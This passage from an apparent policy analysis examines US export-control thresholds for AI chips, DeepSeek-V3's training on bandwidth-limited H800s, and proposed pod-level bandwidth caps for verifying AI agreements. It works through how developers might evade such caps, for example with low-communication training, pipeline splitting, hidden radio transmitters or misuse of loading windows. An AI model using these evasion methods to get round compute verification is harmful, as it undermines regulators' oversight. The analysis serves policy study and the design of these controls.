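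Without the bandwidth condition, the Bureau needed another way to avoid restricting gaming chips. It exempted chips that manufacturers do not design or market for data centres, provided their score is below 4,800. Companies could export faster gaming chips, such as the RTX 4090, to China after notifying the Bureau. The distinction between gaming and data-centre chips rests partly on how a company markets them, whereas bandwidth is at least a physical property. The Bureau evidently had doubts about this too, because it asked the public how to define "not designed or marketed" for data centres more precisely.

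### Total processing performance and performance density

The 2023 rule renamed the processing score total processing performance (TPP) and gave it a formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third. The factor of 2 counts the multiplication and the addition separately, as is usual in the industry. The bit length is that of the inputs to the multiplication, which settles the ambiguity over 32-bit totals. For a chip that can calculate at several bit lengths, the highest resulting TPP counts. Manufacturers cannot use the higher speeds they advertise for sparse matrices, where the chip can skip the many entries that are zero.

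The H100's 989.5 trillion operations per second at 16 bits correspond to 494.75 MacTOPS, so its TPP is 2 × 494.75 × 16, or 15,832.

Performance density is TPP divided by the "applicable die area" in square millimetres. A die is a single piece of silicon. The H100 has a TPP of 15,832 and a die of 814 mm², so its performance density is about 19.4. The A100 has a die of 826 mm² and a performance density of about 6.0.

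A density threshold prevents what the Bureau called the workaround of buying more, smaller chips. Suppose a manufacturer cut the H100 design into four equal chips. Each would have a TPP of 3,958, below the threshold of 4,800, and a buyer could join four of them to get the same computing speed. But each would also have a quarter of the H100's area, so its density would still be 19.4, as it would with any number of equal parts.

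In the trade press, Hsiao (2023) described the new parameter as a way to slow China's development of chiplets, small dies that manufacturers combine in one package. The rule adds together the TPPs of dies that are already in one package, so density matters when the dies arrive as separate chips.

The two numbers define two levels of control. The table shows how those levels applied to data-centre chips bound for China when the rule took effect in November 2023.

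| TPP | Performance density | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence, normally refused |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence, normally refused |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | Notification, then a decision within 25 days |
| 1,600 to below 4,800 | 3.2 to below 5.92 | Notification, then a decision within 25 days |

At the end of the 25 days, the government could let the shipment go ahead or require a licence after all.

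The density test applies only to chips with a TPP of at least 1,600. If the manufacturer cut the H100 into ten chips instead of four, each would have a TPP of 1,583, and the entry would not cover them. Ten of them would still match one H100 in arithmetic. The buyer would have to connect them, and the preceding analysis of training traffic suggests that this could be a real handicap, but the 2023 rule does not limit how fast the connections may be.

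Another way to comply is to use more silicon for the same speed. The rule makes this harder by counting only logic dies with modern, non-planar transistors, so a designer can't lower the density by adding a large, cheap die from an older production process. Adding modern silicon does lower it, even if much of that silicon is idle.

NVIDIA took this approach with the H20, which it designed for China after the 2023 rule. The H20 uses the same 814 mm² die design as the H100 but performs only 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Its TPP of 2,368 and density of about 2.9 are just below the limits of 2,400 and 3.2, so it falls outside both levels of control.

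The 2022 rule had led NVIDIA to sell China fast processors with slow links, such as the H800. The 2023 rule, which dropped the bandwidth criterion, led it to sell slower processors with faster links, such as the H20. The H20's NVLink rate is 900 GB/s, the same as the H100's and more than twice the H800's. Its memory capacity of 96 GB and memory bandwidth of 4 TB/s are both higher than the H100's. For every trillion operations per second, the H20 has about 6 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth, compared with 0.4 GB/s for the H800.

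The 2023 rule also gave foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, a warning sign. If a customer headquartered in China orders a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the foundry should suspect that the order needs a licence. The Bureau wanted criteria that a foundry already knows or can easily find out, and link speed is not among them.

### A limit for groups of chips

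The Bureau had dropped bandwidth as a criterion for single chips, but it asked the public about another way to use it. Chips would be exempt from the licence requirement if technical measures prevented buyers from joining large numbers of them to train powerful models.

The Bureau's example was a product containing up to 256 accelerators, along with processors and network cards. The devices could communicate quickly with each other, but their communication with anything outside the set was limited to 1 GB/s in at least one direction. Each device might prove its membership with a cryptographic signature, using a secret key held in a tamper-proof part of the chip. This is an early official description of what later proposals call a fixed set.

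A limit of 1 GB/s shared among 256 accelerators allows each about 4 megabytes per second. The 2022 rule allowed each chip just under 300 GB/s each way, roughly 77,000 times as much. The 1 GB/s limit is also less than a hundredth of what a pod needed for data parallelism in the Llama example, so it would have obstructed the standard method of training, which the 2022 threshold was not designed to do.

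In 2022, slow links exempted a chip even though its buyer could still combine it with thousands of others. The proposal would have exempted a chip only if its manufacturer showed that the restriction prevented large training runs and was hard to circumvent. The Bureau asked for specific designs, with estimates of cost, development time and demand. It did not adopt the exemption in the 2023 rule.

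### The H20 letter of April 2025

In April 2025, the US government again made interconnect bandwidth a reason for requiring a licence, this time through an instruction to NVIDIA rather than an amendment to entry 3A090. NVIDIA (2025) disclosed in a securities filing that the government had informed it on 9 April of a new licence requirement for the H20 and any other circuits achieving the H20's "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". The requirement covered exports to China (including Hong Kong and Macau), to other countries under US arms embargoes, and to companies with headquarters or a parent company in any of these places.

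Unlike the 2022 test, this one includes no minimum computing speed. The H20's processing score is only about half of the 4,800 that the 2022 entry required, so under that rule it would have been free to export despite its fast links. The word "or" also makes this test harder to escape by slowing the links, since a chip can still meet it through its memory. If a designer reduces both rates a little, the "combination" might still be enough.

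NVIDIA's filing does not explain how to calculate such a combination. This makes compliance uncertain, but it also leaves designers without a precise threshold to stay just below. Fortune (2025) reported that the controls also covered AMD's MI308 and equivalent chips, and that NVIDIA expected a charge of $5.5 billion.

The government said it was concerned that buyers might use the chips in a supercomputer in China, or divert them to one. Since 2022, US rules have separately restricted exports for supercomputers above a certain size. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had argued that Chinese companies were probably already building such systems with the H20. According to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, the institute alleged that Tencent had trained a large model at a site equipped with H20s, and that this very probably violated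 the supercomputer rules.

If it was right, it exposes a weakness in the 2023 thresholds. A single H20 computes slowly, but its fast links make it easier to use many together, and about seven H20s match one H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. A test of each chip's speed doesn't measure this combined speed. However, the H20's fast memory also makes it attractive for inference, which may be why many buyers wanted it.

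The policy did not stay strict for long. Fortune (2025) reported in August that the administration had signalled in late July that it might allow H20 sales as part of a trade truce with China. This reversal did not involve any new finding about bandwidth.

### The H200 terms of January 2026

The next change concerned much faster chips. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that the government would allow sales of NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China in return for a 25% fee, as JD Supra recounts. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) published a rule that moved eligible applications from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, though exporters still need a licence.

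To be eligible, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 GB/s. DRAM is a computer's usual working memory, including the memory stacks in a GPU's package. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) adds that the chip must not be for a restricted user or purpose, and that the exporter must meet further conditions.

Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* compares the two chips with these limits. The H200 has a TPP of 15,832, the same as the H100 and H800, and a memory rate of 4.8 TB/s. AMD's chip has a TPP of 20,800 and a memory rate of 6 TB/s, which put it 1% below the TPP limit and 8% below the memory limit. As with the A100 in 2022, the government seems to have based the thresholds on existing products.

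The 2026 rule also joins two conditions with "and", but it applies them to favourable treatment instead of to the licence requirement. In 2022 a chip needed a licence only if both values were high, so a manufacturer could avoid the requirement by reducing one of them. In 2026 a chip gets the more favourable review only if both values are low. Cutting the memory rate of a processor with a TPP of 30,000 would not qualify it for that review, because its TPP would still be too high.

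The 2026 rule limits a different kind of bandwidth from the 2022 rule. The 2022 rule counted traffic with every kind of chip except volatile memory. The 2026 bandwidth limit counts only traffic with DRAM, which is volatile memory, so it ignores the links between accelerators. The H200's NVLink rate is 900 GB/s, 50% above the 2022 threshold, and NVIDIA could double it without bringing the chip closer to either limit in the 2026 rule.

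## How much did slower links hold back the chips sold to China?

The best-documented case is DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. The Chinese company DeepSeek (2024) trained it on 2,048 H800s, the version of the H100 whose links NVIDIA had slowed to comply with the 2022 US rule. Training took 2.788 million GPU-hours, of which 2.664 million went into the first stage, when the model processed 14.8 trillion tokens in less than two months. At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, the whole run cost $5.6 million, not counting earlier research and trial runs.

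DeepSeek did not repeat the run on H100s, so any estimate of the slower links' effect has to rely on the details of this run and on calculation.

The cluster had 256 servers with eight H800s each. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), the DeepSeek team's own account of the hardware, gives the NVLink rate inside a server as 200 GB/s each way, of which about 160 GB/s is usable. Between servers, each GPU had its own adapter for InfiniBand, a network type common in supercomputers. The adapter ran at 400 Gb/s, or 50 GB/s each way, of which about 40 GB/s was usable.

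DeepSeek had slower links than an H100 owner inside each server, but equally fast ones between servers. Zhao and colleagues present the eight adapters per server as compensation for the slower NVLink, but SemiAnalysis' *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* describes NVIDIA's own H100 cluster as having the same eight 400 Gb/s InfiniBand links per server.

### How DeepSeek designed around the links

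Most of the traffic came from sending data to DeepSeek-V3's experts and back. Nearly every layer of the model has 256 specialised experts, spread over 64 GPUs in eight servers, and each token's data must go to eight of those experts in every such layer. DeepSeek reports that this exchange would have taken about as long as the computing itself.

DeepSeek-V3's designers first limited each token to experts on at most four servers. Without this limit, a token's eight experts could be on eight different servers, and its data would cross the InfiniBand network eight times. The data cross InfiniBand once per server, and NVLink then passes copies to the right GPUs inside each server. The limit therefore halves the worst-case traffic between servers.

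The drawback is that a token sometimes can't use the experts that would suit it best. Zhao and colleagues say they tested each such technique on smaller models for its effect on accuracy. They report a loss of accuracy below 0.25% from calculating with 8-bit numbers, but give no figure for restricting the choice of experts.

The 8-bit numbers also saved bandwidth. Data sent to the experts take up one byte per number instead of two, while the results return at two bytes because they need more precision. The team tried a more compact format for the results, which worked in tests, but they left it out because converting the numbers could have added 50% to 100% overhead to the exchange.

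The engineers then overlapped most of the remaining communication with computation. Their scheduling method, DualPipe, pairs the forward pass of one portion of the batch with the backward pass of another, so the GPU can compute on one portion while the other's data is in transit. DualPipe also feeds portions into the 16-stage pipeline from both ends, which reduces the stages' idle time. If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, and half of that time is spent computing weight gradients, DeepSeek's formulas give an idle time equal to 14 forward passes, compared with 45 for the standard schedule.

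DualPipe requires two copies of the model's parameters and raises peak activation memory by a sixteenth. DeepSeek considered this acceptable because each GPU holds only a few experts. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) points to later work showing that the second copy is avoidable because the pipeline does not need to run in both directions.

Moving data took up 20 of the H800's 132 cores, or 15%. These cores only sent, forwarded and added up data, and their circuits for matrix multiplication went unused. If training speed depended only on the number of cores, freeing all 20 for computation would make training 18% faster. But an H100 would also need some cores to move data, so the slower NVLink caused only part of this loss.

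Finally, DeepSeek trained the model without tensor parallelism, which Zhao and colleagues call inefficient at the H800's NVLink rate. The experts were spread over 64 GPUs, but without tensor parallelism each GPU needed a full copy of the other parts of its layers. The engineers therefore had to save memory elsewhere. For example, they recomputed some intermediate results instead of storing them, which DeepSeek describes as a minor overhead.

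### How fast the run was

Zhao and colleagues broke down a training step that processed 63 million tokens in 19.9 seconds. The pipeline was idle for 2.1 of those seconds, or about 10%. Each GPU performed 432 trillion useful operations per second, which is 44% of its rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic.

That percentage overstates how fully the run used the chips, because DeepSeek did most of the multiplications with 8-bit numbers, which the chips can process twice as fast. Measured against the 8-bit speed, the figure would be 22%. Some of the work still needed higher precision, so the true utilisation was between the two figures.

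NVIDIA reports 797 trillion operations per second per H100 in benchmark runs with 512 and 768 GPUs and full-speed NVLink, which is 1.8 times DeepSeek's rate. But NVIDIA and DeepSeek trained different models with different software, and NVIDIA had tuned its software for the benchmark, so the gap doesn't measure how much slower links held DeepSeek back.

### The slowdown to expect

The earlier formula for data parallelism predicts that slower links would have almost no effect. DeepSeek's 2,048 GPUs held two copies of the model, each spread over 1,024 GPUs and processing half of the tokens in a step. With four-byte gradients, each copy had to send 2.7 TB per step, or about 0.13 GB/s per GPU. The real rate was perhaps a few times higher, because GPUs also held duplicates of the parts of the model that contain no experts. Either rate is a small fraction of what one InfiniBand adapter can carry,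 and cutting NVLink from 900 to 400 GB/s hardly matters at such rates.

Tensor parallelism depends much more on NVLink. The example model from the section on training traffic has 121 billion parameters and runs on 4,096 GPUs, with each layer split across eight of them. Tensor parallelism sends about 71 GB to every GPU in each step. If each GPU performs 400 trillion useful operations per second, as an H100 might, the computation takes 1.9 seconds. The transfer takes 0.16 seconds at the H100's NVLink rate and 0.35 seconds at the H800's. If none of the transfer overlaps with computation, the H800's slower NVLink makes each step about 10% longer.

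The A100 computes a third as fast as the H100, so data have more time to arrive, and its NVLink rate fell only from 600 to 400 GB/s in the A800. The table compares the two cases. It assumes that all chips reach about 40% of their rated speed and that communication does not overlap with computation. The first row uses the Llama 3.1 example, with all gradients sent over NVLink.

| What travels over NVLink | A100 to A800 | H100 to H800 |
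|---|---|---|
| Gradients from data parallelism | under 0.1% slower | 0.3% slower |
| Partial results from tensor parallelism | 2% slower | 10% slower |
| Limiting case: NVLink sets the pace entirely | 50% longer | 125% longer |

The last row is a ceiling that no sensible developer would get near, since there are other ways to divide the work.

The exchange with the experts is heavier than either of these, but most of the time it took was spent sending data between servers. For each token, a GPU sends 7,168 numbers to as many as four servers, using one byte per number on the way out and two on the way back. With 58 layers of experts and a similar exchange in the backward pass, each GPU sent up to about 300 GB per step over InfiniBand. At 40 GB/s, this takes between 7 and 8 seconds. Without overlapping communication and computation, a 20-second step could have taken almost 28 seconds.

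A faster NVLink would not have shortened this exchange. DeepSeek calculates that NVLink could pass a token on to 3.2 experts in the time InfiniBand needed to deliver it to one server. Each token went to eight experts in four servers, so NVLink had to reach only two per server on average. DeepSeek could have used 13 experts per token without lengthening the exchange. The H100's NVLink, which is more than twice as fast, might have let DeepSeek draw each token's experts from two servers instead of four. That would have halved the InfiniBand traffic again but narrowed the choice of experts further.

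All of this suggests that the H800's slower links reduced training speed by somewhere between almost nothing and 20%, with about 10% a reasonable guess for a developer who relied on tensor parallelism. This rough estimate comes from arithmetic, not a controlled test. The slowdown might be greater for larger dense models. DeepSeek-V3 needs 250 billion operations per token in training, about a tenth of what Zhao and colleagues calculate for Llama 3.1 405B, and was trained on a cluster about an eighth the size of Meta's.

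### The case that the limit had real costs

At the GPU rental price DeepSeek assumed, a 10% slowdown would add around 280,000 GPU-hours, or $560,000, to a run like this one, which a company training a frontier model could afford. The larger cost was probably engineering time, which the $5.6 million figure leaves out. Zhao and colleagues call the NVLink reduction "significant" and a challenge for demanding workloads. DeepSeek's engineers wrote their own low-level communication code, adjusted how many cores handled communication, and designed the way the model chooses experts to suit the network. A less skilled team with the same chips might have lost much more than 10%.

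The two accounts also contain long lists of requests to chip makers. One request near the top is for a separate processor to handle network traffic, which would free the 20 cores. But many of these requests would make just as much sense for an H100. Some of DeepSeek's measures were also useful on any chip. For example, limiting each token to four servers reduced traffic on InfiniBand, which was no slower than in H100 clusters.

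A shortage of chips may have held DeepSeek back more than slow links did. Its network design had room for 16,384 GPUs, but the company installed just over 2,000 because of "policy and regulatory constraints", according to Zhao and colleagues. They don't say which rules, but the licence requirement of October 2023 covered the H800. Eight times as many chips would have helped DeepSeek far more than full-speed NVLink on the ones it had.

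### Chips designed to fit the limits

DeepSeek had to adapt its software to a chip that NVIDIA had already built, but designers can also start from the rules and look for the best chip that complies. Ning and Wentzlaff (2025) did this for inference in *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*. They worked out which chip features are restricted by the US limits on total processing performance, device bandwidth and performance density, then searched a wide range of compliant designs.

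Their best designs were faster than a baseline chip that the rules restrict, by 4% at prefill, in which the model processes the user's prompt, and by 27% at decoding, in which it produces the answer one token at a time. Prefill requires a lot of computing, which the rules limit directly. Decoding speed usually depends on how fast data moves between the chip and its memory, as DeepSeek also found with its own model. The rules of 2022 and 2023 did not limit that rate, so designers could speed up decoding while complying with them.

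These percentages apply to designs that obey the limits in combination, so they do not isolate the effect of device bandwidth. They also can't be applied to training on thousands of chips. But the study found that theoretical computing speed alone is a loose guide to a chip's performance. When Ning and Wentzlaff combined it with constraints on the chip's architecture, the range of performance among designs with the same score became up to 42.4 times narrower. They argue that regulators should decide which workload they want to limit and then restrict the features it depends on. In his thesis, *Computer Architecture Under Economic Constraints*, Ning (2025) writes that the current rules "seem counterintuitive" to the way architects normally design chips.

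### The wrong thing to limit, or too small a cut?

One explanation for the weak effect is that bandwidth was the wrong thing to limit. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, took roughly this view before the government dropped the bandwidth criterion. In remarks that appear in CNAS's *America's Commercial Sanctions on China Could Get Much Worse*, he said restricting computing power alone would be simpler than looking for a "sweet spot between computing power and interconnect bandwidth". But such a rule might also have covered gaming chips.

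Other critics object to fixed technical thresholds in general. *Where the Chips Fall*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, attributes the workarounds of 2022 partly to overreliance on static criteria. The subtitle of *Whack-a-Chip* (2024) goes further and calls hardware-centric export controls futile.

The details of DeepSeek's run better fit the other explanation, that the cut was far too small and fell on the less important link. Bandwidth clearly mattered, since DeepSeek set aside 15% of its cores to move data. But the 2022 rule added up the bandwidth of all a chip's connections, so NVIDIA could make the whole cut to NVLink and leave the connection to the cluster network unchanged.

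The cut was also small enough for clever engineering to offset. NVIDIA slowed NVLink by a factor of 2.25. DeepSeek reduced its worst-case InfiniBand traffic by a factor of about 2.7 by limiting each token to four servers and sending data to the experts in 8-bit form. InfiniBand is a different link from the one NVIDIA slowed, but these savings give a rough idea of how much a skilled team can gain without changing the basic training method.

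A tenfold cut to the bandwidth of the InfiniBand adapters would have been much harder to compensate for. At 5 GB/s, exchanging data with the experts would have taken about a minute per step, three times as long as the entire step actually took.

The limit the Bureau of Industry and Security suggested in 2023, 1 GB/s for a set of up to 256 accelerators, is stricter still. If DeepSeek had used eight such sets, each holding four of the 16 pipeline stages, the traffic to and from the experts would have stayed inside the sets, at full speed. But in every step, a set in the middle of the pipeline would have had to send about 900 GB of activations and their gradients to its neighbours, and about 670 GB of parameter gradients to the set with the same layers in the other copy of the model. Sending all of this at 1 GB/s would have taken 26 minutes, making training about 80 times slower than it was.

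That figure assumes that DeepSeek would have kept training the same way, which is doubtful because its engineers put a lot of effort into working around a much milder limit.

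## Can a bandwidth limit block training and still allow inference?

A bandwidth limit at the edge of a pod can block training and still allow inference only if it is far below the data rate of training and above that of inference. Proposals of this kind go back to the fixed set, which Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, introduced in 2024. In their design, a chip communicates at high speed only with a preauthorised group of other chips. A buyer could use each group freely but would struggle to combine many groups in one large training run.

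### A fixed pod or an adjustable cap

O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues describe two versions. The fixed pod follows the original design, and its chips check for altered firmware or extra connections and shut down if they find either. The adjustable cap, described earlier, has no predefined group of chips. It can limit total bandwidth instead of the number of connected chips, and if the regulator lowers the cap, the chips cut connections automatically.

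The adjustable cap suits a regulator that trusts some operators more than others, but an attacker could raise the cap with a forged instruction. A fixed pod avoids that risk but is harder to maintain. Chips in large clusters fail often enough that operators have to swap them, and O'Gara and colleagues do not settle how a pod could accept a replacement without also accepting extra chips. They also do not settle how large a pod should be or how much outside bandwidth it should have.

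Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart suggest values for both in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They would put the limit in the network instead of the chips, so an operator could apply it to chips already in use. Each pod would have a physical switch with two settings, for example 1 Mb/s and 400 Gb/s. Inspectors and security cameras would confirm the setting without revealing the operator's code, data or model.

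### From gradients and tokens to a limit

Scher and Thiergart use the example of Llama 3.1 405B running in pods of 128 H100s. A smaller pod could also run the model. At two bytes per parameter, the model takes up 812 GB, which is too much for one server with eight H100s (640 GB of memory) but fits in two. However, larger pods run inference more efficiently, and it would be hard to get operators to accept a limit that made inference expensive.

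Each pod has to send and receive 131 GB/s of gradients during training, as calculated earlier, but only tokens have to cross the edge of the pod during inference. Llama's vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits can identify each one (2¹⁷ is 131,072). Meta reported that 16 GPUs could read about 5,000 prompt tokens per second. At that rate, a pod of 128 GPUs would read 40,000 tokens per second, or 85 KB/s. Writing answers is slower, at about 1,000 tokens per second on 16 GPUs, or 17 KB/s for the pod. Scher and Thiergart use the higher figure to be conservative. As a check, they also calculate how fast the pod takes in tokens during training and get 45 KB/s.

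Gradients therefore need about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as tokens. A short calculation shows that this ratio does not depend on the speed of the pod. Reading one token takes only a forward pass, or 2N operations for a model with N parameters, so a pod with a useful speed of C operations per second can read C/(2N) tokens per second. At t bytes per token, this requires tC/(2N) bytes per second. Gradients require bC/(6T), where b is the number of bytes per gradient and T the number of tokens the pod processes in each training step. Dividing the gradient rate by the token rate gives:

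bN ÷ (3tT)

C cancels out, so the ratio is the same whether the pod computes with transistors or with light. For Llama, the formula gives about 970,000, which is lower than Scher and Thiergart's ratio because the formula assumes that the pod reads prompts as efficiently as it trains. But both rates grow in proportion to C, so a limit fixed in kilobytes per second becomes stricter for both training and inference as chips get faster, and the regulator would have to keep raising it.

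The ratio of 1.5 million between training and inference applies only to standard data parallelism, and a developer who faced a limit would change the method. Scher and Thiergart allow for this by assuming that low-communication training makes each exchange 100 times smaller and 100 times less frequent. They call this adjustment rough and a large source of error. Under this assumption, each pod sends 8.12 GB every 620 seconds, or 13.1 MB/s, and the ratio falls to about 150.

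Scher and Thiergart propose a limit of 125 KB/s (1 Mb/s) in each direction, to slow even this kind of training by a factor of about 100. That is only about 50% more bandwidth than is needed to carry the tokens. In 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security suggested a limit of 1 GB/s, which is 8,000 times higher. For a pod of this size, that limit would slow standard data parallelism by a factor of about 130 but would not slow the low-communication version.

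### How much the limit would slow training

In the low-communication version, a pod trains alone for 100 steps (620 seconds) and then has to exchange 8.12 GB. At 125 KB/s, the exchange takes 18 hours. Even if the pod keeps computing during the exchange, each round takes 18 hours instead of about 10 minutes. That is 105 times as long, so a two-month run would take more than 17 years.

Slowed by a factor of 105, the roughly 125 pods in Meta's cluster would together do about as much work as one pod could alone. A developer with 1,000 pods, or 128,000 chips, could do at most the work of about ten, and possibly less, because so many pods might exceed the critical batch size and waste part of their work.

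The limit does not stop a single pod from training a model. At the speed assumed earlier, a pod of 128 H100s would need about six years to reach 10²⁵ operations, the amount above which the EU AI Act presumes a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. The pod could train smaller models, and a pod with faster chips could train larger ones.

Regulators could also set different limits for inbound and outbound traffic, as Scher and Thiergart recommend. Training has to send gradients out of the pod, but inference sends out only answers, which need 17 KB/s in the example. An outbound limit of 20 KB/s would make the low-communication run about 650 times slower without slowing incoming prompts.

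Pipeline parallelism needs far less bandwidth between pods than data parallelism, so Scher and Thiergart also check whether a developer could use it to get around the limit. In their example, which favours the evader, a developer claims to be running inference on 128 pods but is really training one model spread over all of them. The model is 128 times as deep as Llama and unusually narrow, with only 5,000 activations per token instead of Llama's 16,384. At two bytes per activation, each token takes up 10,000 bytes, so a 125 KB/s link can carry 12.5 tokens per second. If the developer could compress the activations 100-fold, the link could carry 1,250 tokens per second. Meta trained Llama at about 2.6 million tokens per second, some 2,000 times faster.

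The result is similar if two pods each hold half of the real Llama model. They would have to exchange about 1.4 GB/s each way, so the limit would slow training by a factor of about 11,000, or 110 with 100-fold compression. That is almost the same factor as for low-communication data parallelism. Scher and Thiergart warn that new model architectures could make activations easier to compress. A developer could also process fewer tokens at a time to make training traffic look like inference traffic, but this would slow training further.

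These numbers assume that the pod has no other outside connection. Scher and Thiergart put the speed of a 5G phone at 500 Mb/s (62.5 MB/s), so a hidden transmitter that fast could carry almost five times the 13.1 MB/s that low-communication training needs. They suggest enclosing each pod in a Faraday cage, a metal screen that blocks radio signals.

### Loading the model

A pod cannot run inference until it has the model in memory, and the model is as large as a full set of gradients. Loading Llama's 812 GB at 125 KB/s would take about 75 days. Any limit that blocks pods from exchanging gradients will also block them from loading models, so it needs an exception for loading.

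Scher and Thiergart propose letting the operator switch the pod to high bandwidth from time to time, for example once every 48 hours. At 400 Gb/s, the model would load in 16 seconds. They leave the details to later work, but one load every 48 hours would average 4.7 MB/s, 38 times what the limit allows.

An evader could use the same 16 seconds to exchange gradients. This would not help much with known methods, because a pod would complete almost 28,000 steps between openings, while the low-communication experiment described earlier exchanged results every 500 steps. The bigger risk is that an operator opens the connection more often or for longer than allowed, so inspectors would have to monitor the switch's setting continuously.

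Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, point out that loading also moves data in only one direction. The exception could therefore apply to incoming data alone. Outgoing gradients would still be subject to the ordinary limit, so exchanging them would still take 18 hours. They also suggest loading models from a server that the inspecting party trusts, which would first check that the data are a permitted model. Finally, they consider counting total traffic over a longer period, so that a rare burst doesn't count as a violation.

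### A test with four GPUs

In a project that Scher supervised, Diana Sarbakysh and Art Moskvin tested the idea on two Microsoft Azure servers. Each had two A100s, and a single 100 Gb/s Ethernet link connected the servers. A small program on each server recorded how much data crossed the link.

For training, they fine-tuned a dense Llama model with 8 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 3.7 billion. For inference, they ran a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on text prompts and used two other models to turn short captions into 1,024-by-1,024-pixel images and five-second video clips. In a further run, they trained the 8-billion-parameter model with DiLoCo, a low-communication method in which each server worked alone for 500 steps before the two combined their results.

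| Workload | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|
| Standard training | 2 to 3 GB/s |
| Low-communication training | None most of the time, with spikes of 150 to 200 MB/s |
| Image generation | Peaks of about 700 KB/s |
| Video generation | Less than for images, with longer pauses |
| Text inference | About 10 KB/s |

Standard training used at least 200,000 times as much bandwidth as text inference. The gap was this wide partly because Sarbakysh and Moskvin split the model's parameters across all four GPUs, so the servers had to fetch missing parameters from each other at every step as well as combine gradients. A developer trying to save bandwidth would not train this way, so the low-communication run is a fairer test of a bandwidth limit.

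That run cut total traffic from more than 10 TB to about 100 GB, but the monitoring still caught it. Sarbakysh and Moskvin had set an alarm for sustained traffic above 1 MB/s, and the run's traffic spikes were at least 150 times higher. A second alarm would go off if traffic exceeded 2 GB in an hour. An evader could avoid the spikes by spreading the traffic evenly over time, but sending 100 GB without triggering the second alarm would take at least 50 hours.

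Stopping such a run is harder than detecting it. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also suggest a hard limit of 1 MB/s, which they say would keep a prohibited run from finishing in a reasonable time. Their totals support this for standard training, where transferring 10 TB would take almost four months at 1 MB/s, compared with about 80 minutes at 2 GB/s. But the low-communication run transfers only 100 GB, which would take 28 hours at 1 MB/s. If that run otherwise took about as long as the standard one, the hard limit would slow it by a factor of roughly 20, well short of the 100 that Scher and Thiergart were aiming for.

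### Inference that needs more than tokens

Scher and Thiergart worried that pictures and video would need more bandwidth than a limit designed for text would allow. They suggested restricting most pods to text and monitoring the others more closely, or letting models receive images but not produce them. Sarbakysh and Moskvin conclude that their test eases this concern, because all three kinds of inference stayed below 1 MB/s.

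However, 1 MB/s is eight times the limit of 125 KB/s that Scher and Thiergart proposed in 2024. The image peaks of 700 KB/s also exceed that limit more than fivefold, and they came from a cluster of four older GPUs that received one request every two seconds. In a pod of 128 chips with the same traffic per chip, the peaks would reach about 22 MB/s, which is more than the 13.1 MB/s that Scher and Thiergart calculated for low-communication training of Llama. A limit on volume alone could not prevent such a pod from training while still allowing it to produce images.

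Image traffic would be easier to reduce than gradient traffic. At one request every two seconds, 700 KB/s is about 1.4 MB per image, so a more compact file format would probably help. Video was less of a problem because it takes so much computing to produce that the GPUs seldom have anything to send.

Even text can exceed the 2024 limit on current hardware. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a group of 72 GPUs running DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, processes up to 10,000 tokens per second per GPU. At two bytes per token, the group needs about 1.4 MB/s, which is more than their threshold and 11 times the 2024 limit. DeepSeek-R1, like DeepSeek-V3, uses about an eleventh as many parameters per token as Llama, so a pod of the same speed can process about 11 times as many tokens.

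Compression could solve this problem for text. Scher and Thiergart expect that an operator could compress tokens to less than one bit each, which would bring the 1.4 MB/s below 90 KB/s. One bit looks optimistic for human-written prompts, which are less predictable than a model's own answers. The operator would also have to compress prompts outside the pod and answers inside it, which adds equipment that inspectors need to understand.

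Splitting one request between pods creates a different kind of traffic. While a model reads a prompt, it stores intermediate results for every token, called the KV cache, so that it does not have to recalculate them for each word of the answer. Some operators use one group of chips to read prompts and another to write answers, so the cache has to move from the first group to the second. *When Does Distributed AI Inference Need More Wide-Area Bandwidth?* (2026) calculates that for a model with 70 billion parameters and prompts of about 4,000 tokens, a 100 Gb/s link can carry only 1.16 requests per second. That is about 10.8 GB per request. A newer design, in which parts of the model share stored results, reduces the cache to about 1.35 GB, but at 125 KB/s the cache for a single request would still take three hours to cross the link.

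An operator under such a limit would have to keep both stages in the same pod, which should be possible for most models if the pods are large enough. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026), which examines whether satellites could do AI computing, finds that a handful of racks could run eight copies of a trillion-parameter model, but assumes 8,000 racks for training a model of that size. The paper is useful evidence because it finds the same difference in scale between inference and training even though it is unrelated to verification.

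The table puts the main figures in order. They refer to groups of different sizes, so it is best to compare orders of magnitude.

| Traffic or limit | Group | Rate each way |
|---|---|---|
| Llama gradients after every step | 128 H100s | 131 GB/s |
| Limit suggested by the US government in 2023 | up to 256 accelerators | 1 GB/s |
| Llama with low-communication training | 128 H100s | 13.1 MB/s |
| DeepSeek-R1, text | 72 current GPUs | 1.4 MB/s |
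| Threshold in the 2026 test | 2 A100s per server | 1 MB/s |
| Image generation, peaks | 4 A100s in total | 0.7 MB/s |
| Limit proposed in 2024 | 128 H100s | 0.125 MB/s |
| Llama, text | 128 H100s | 0.085 MB/s |

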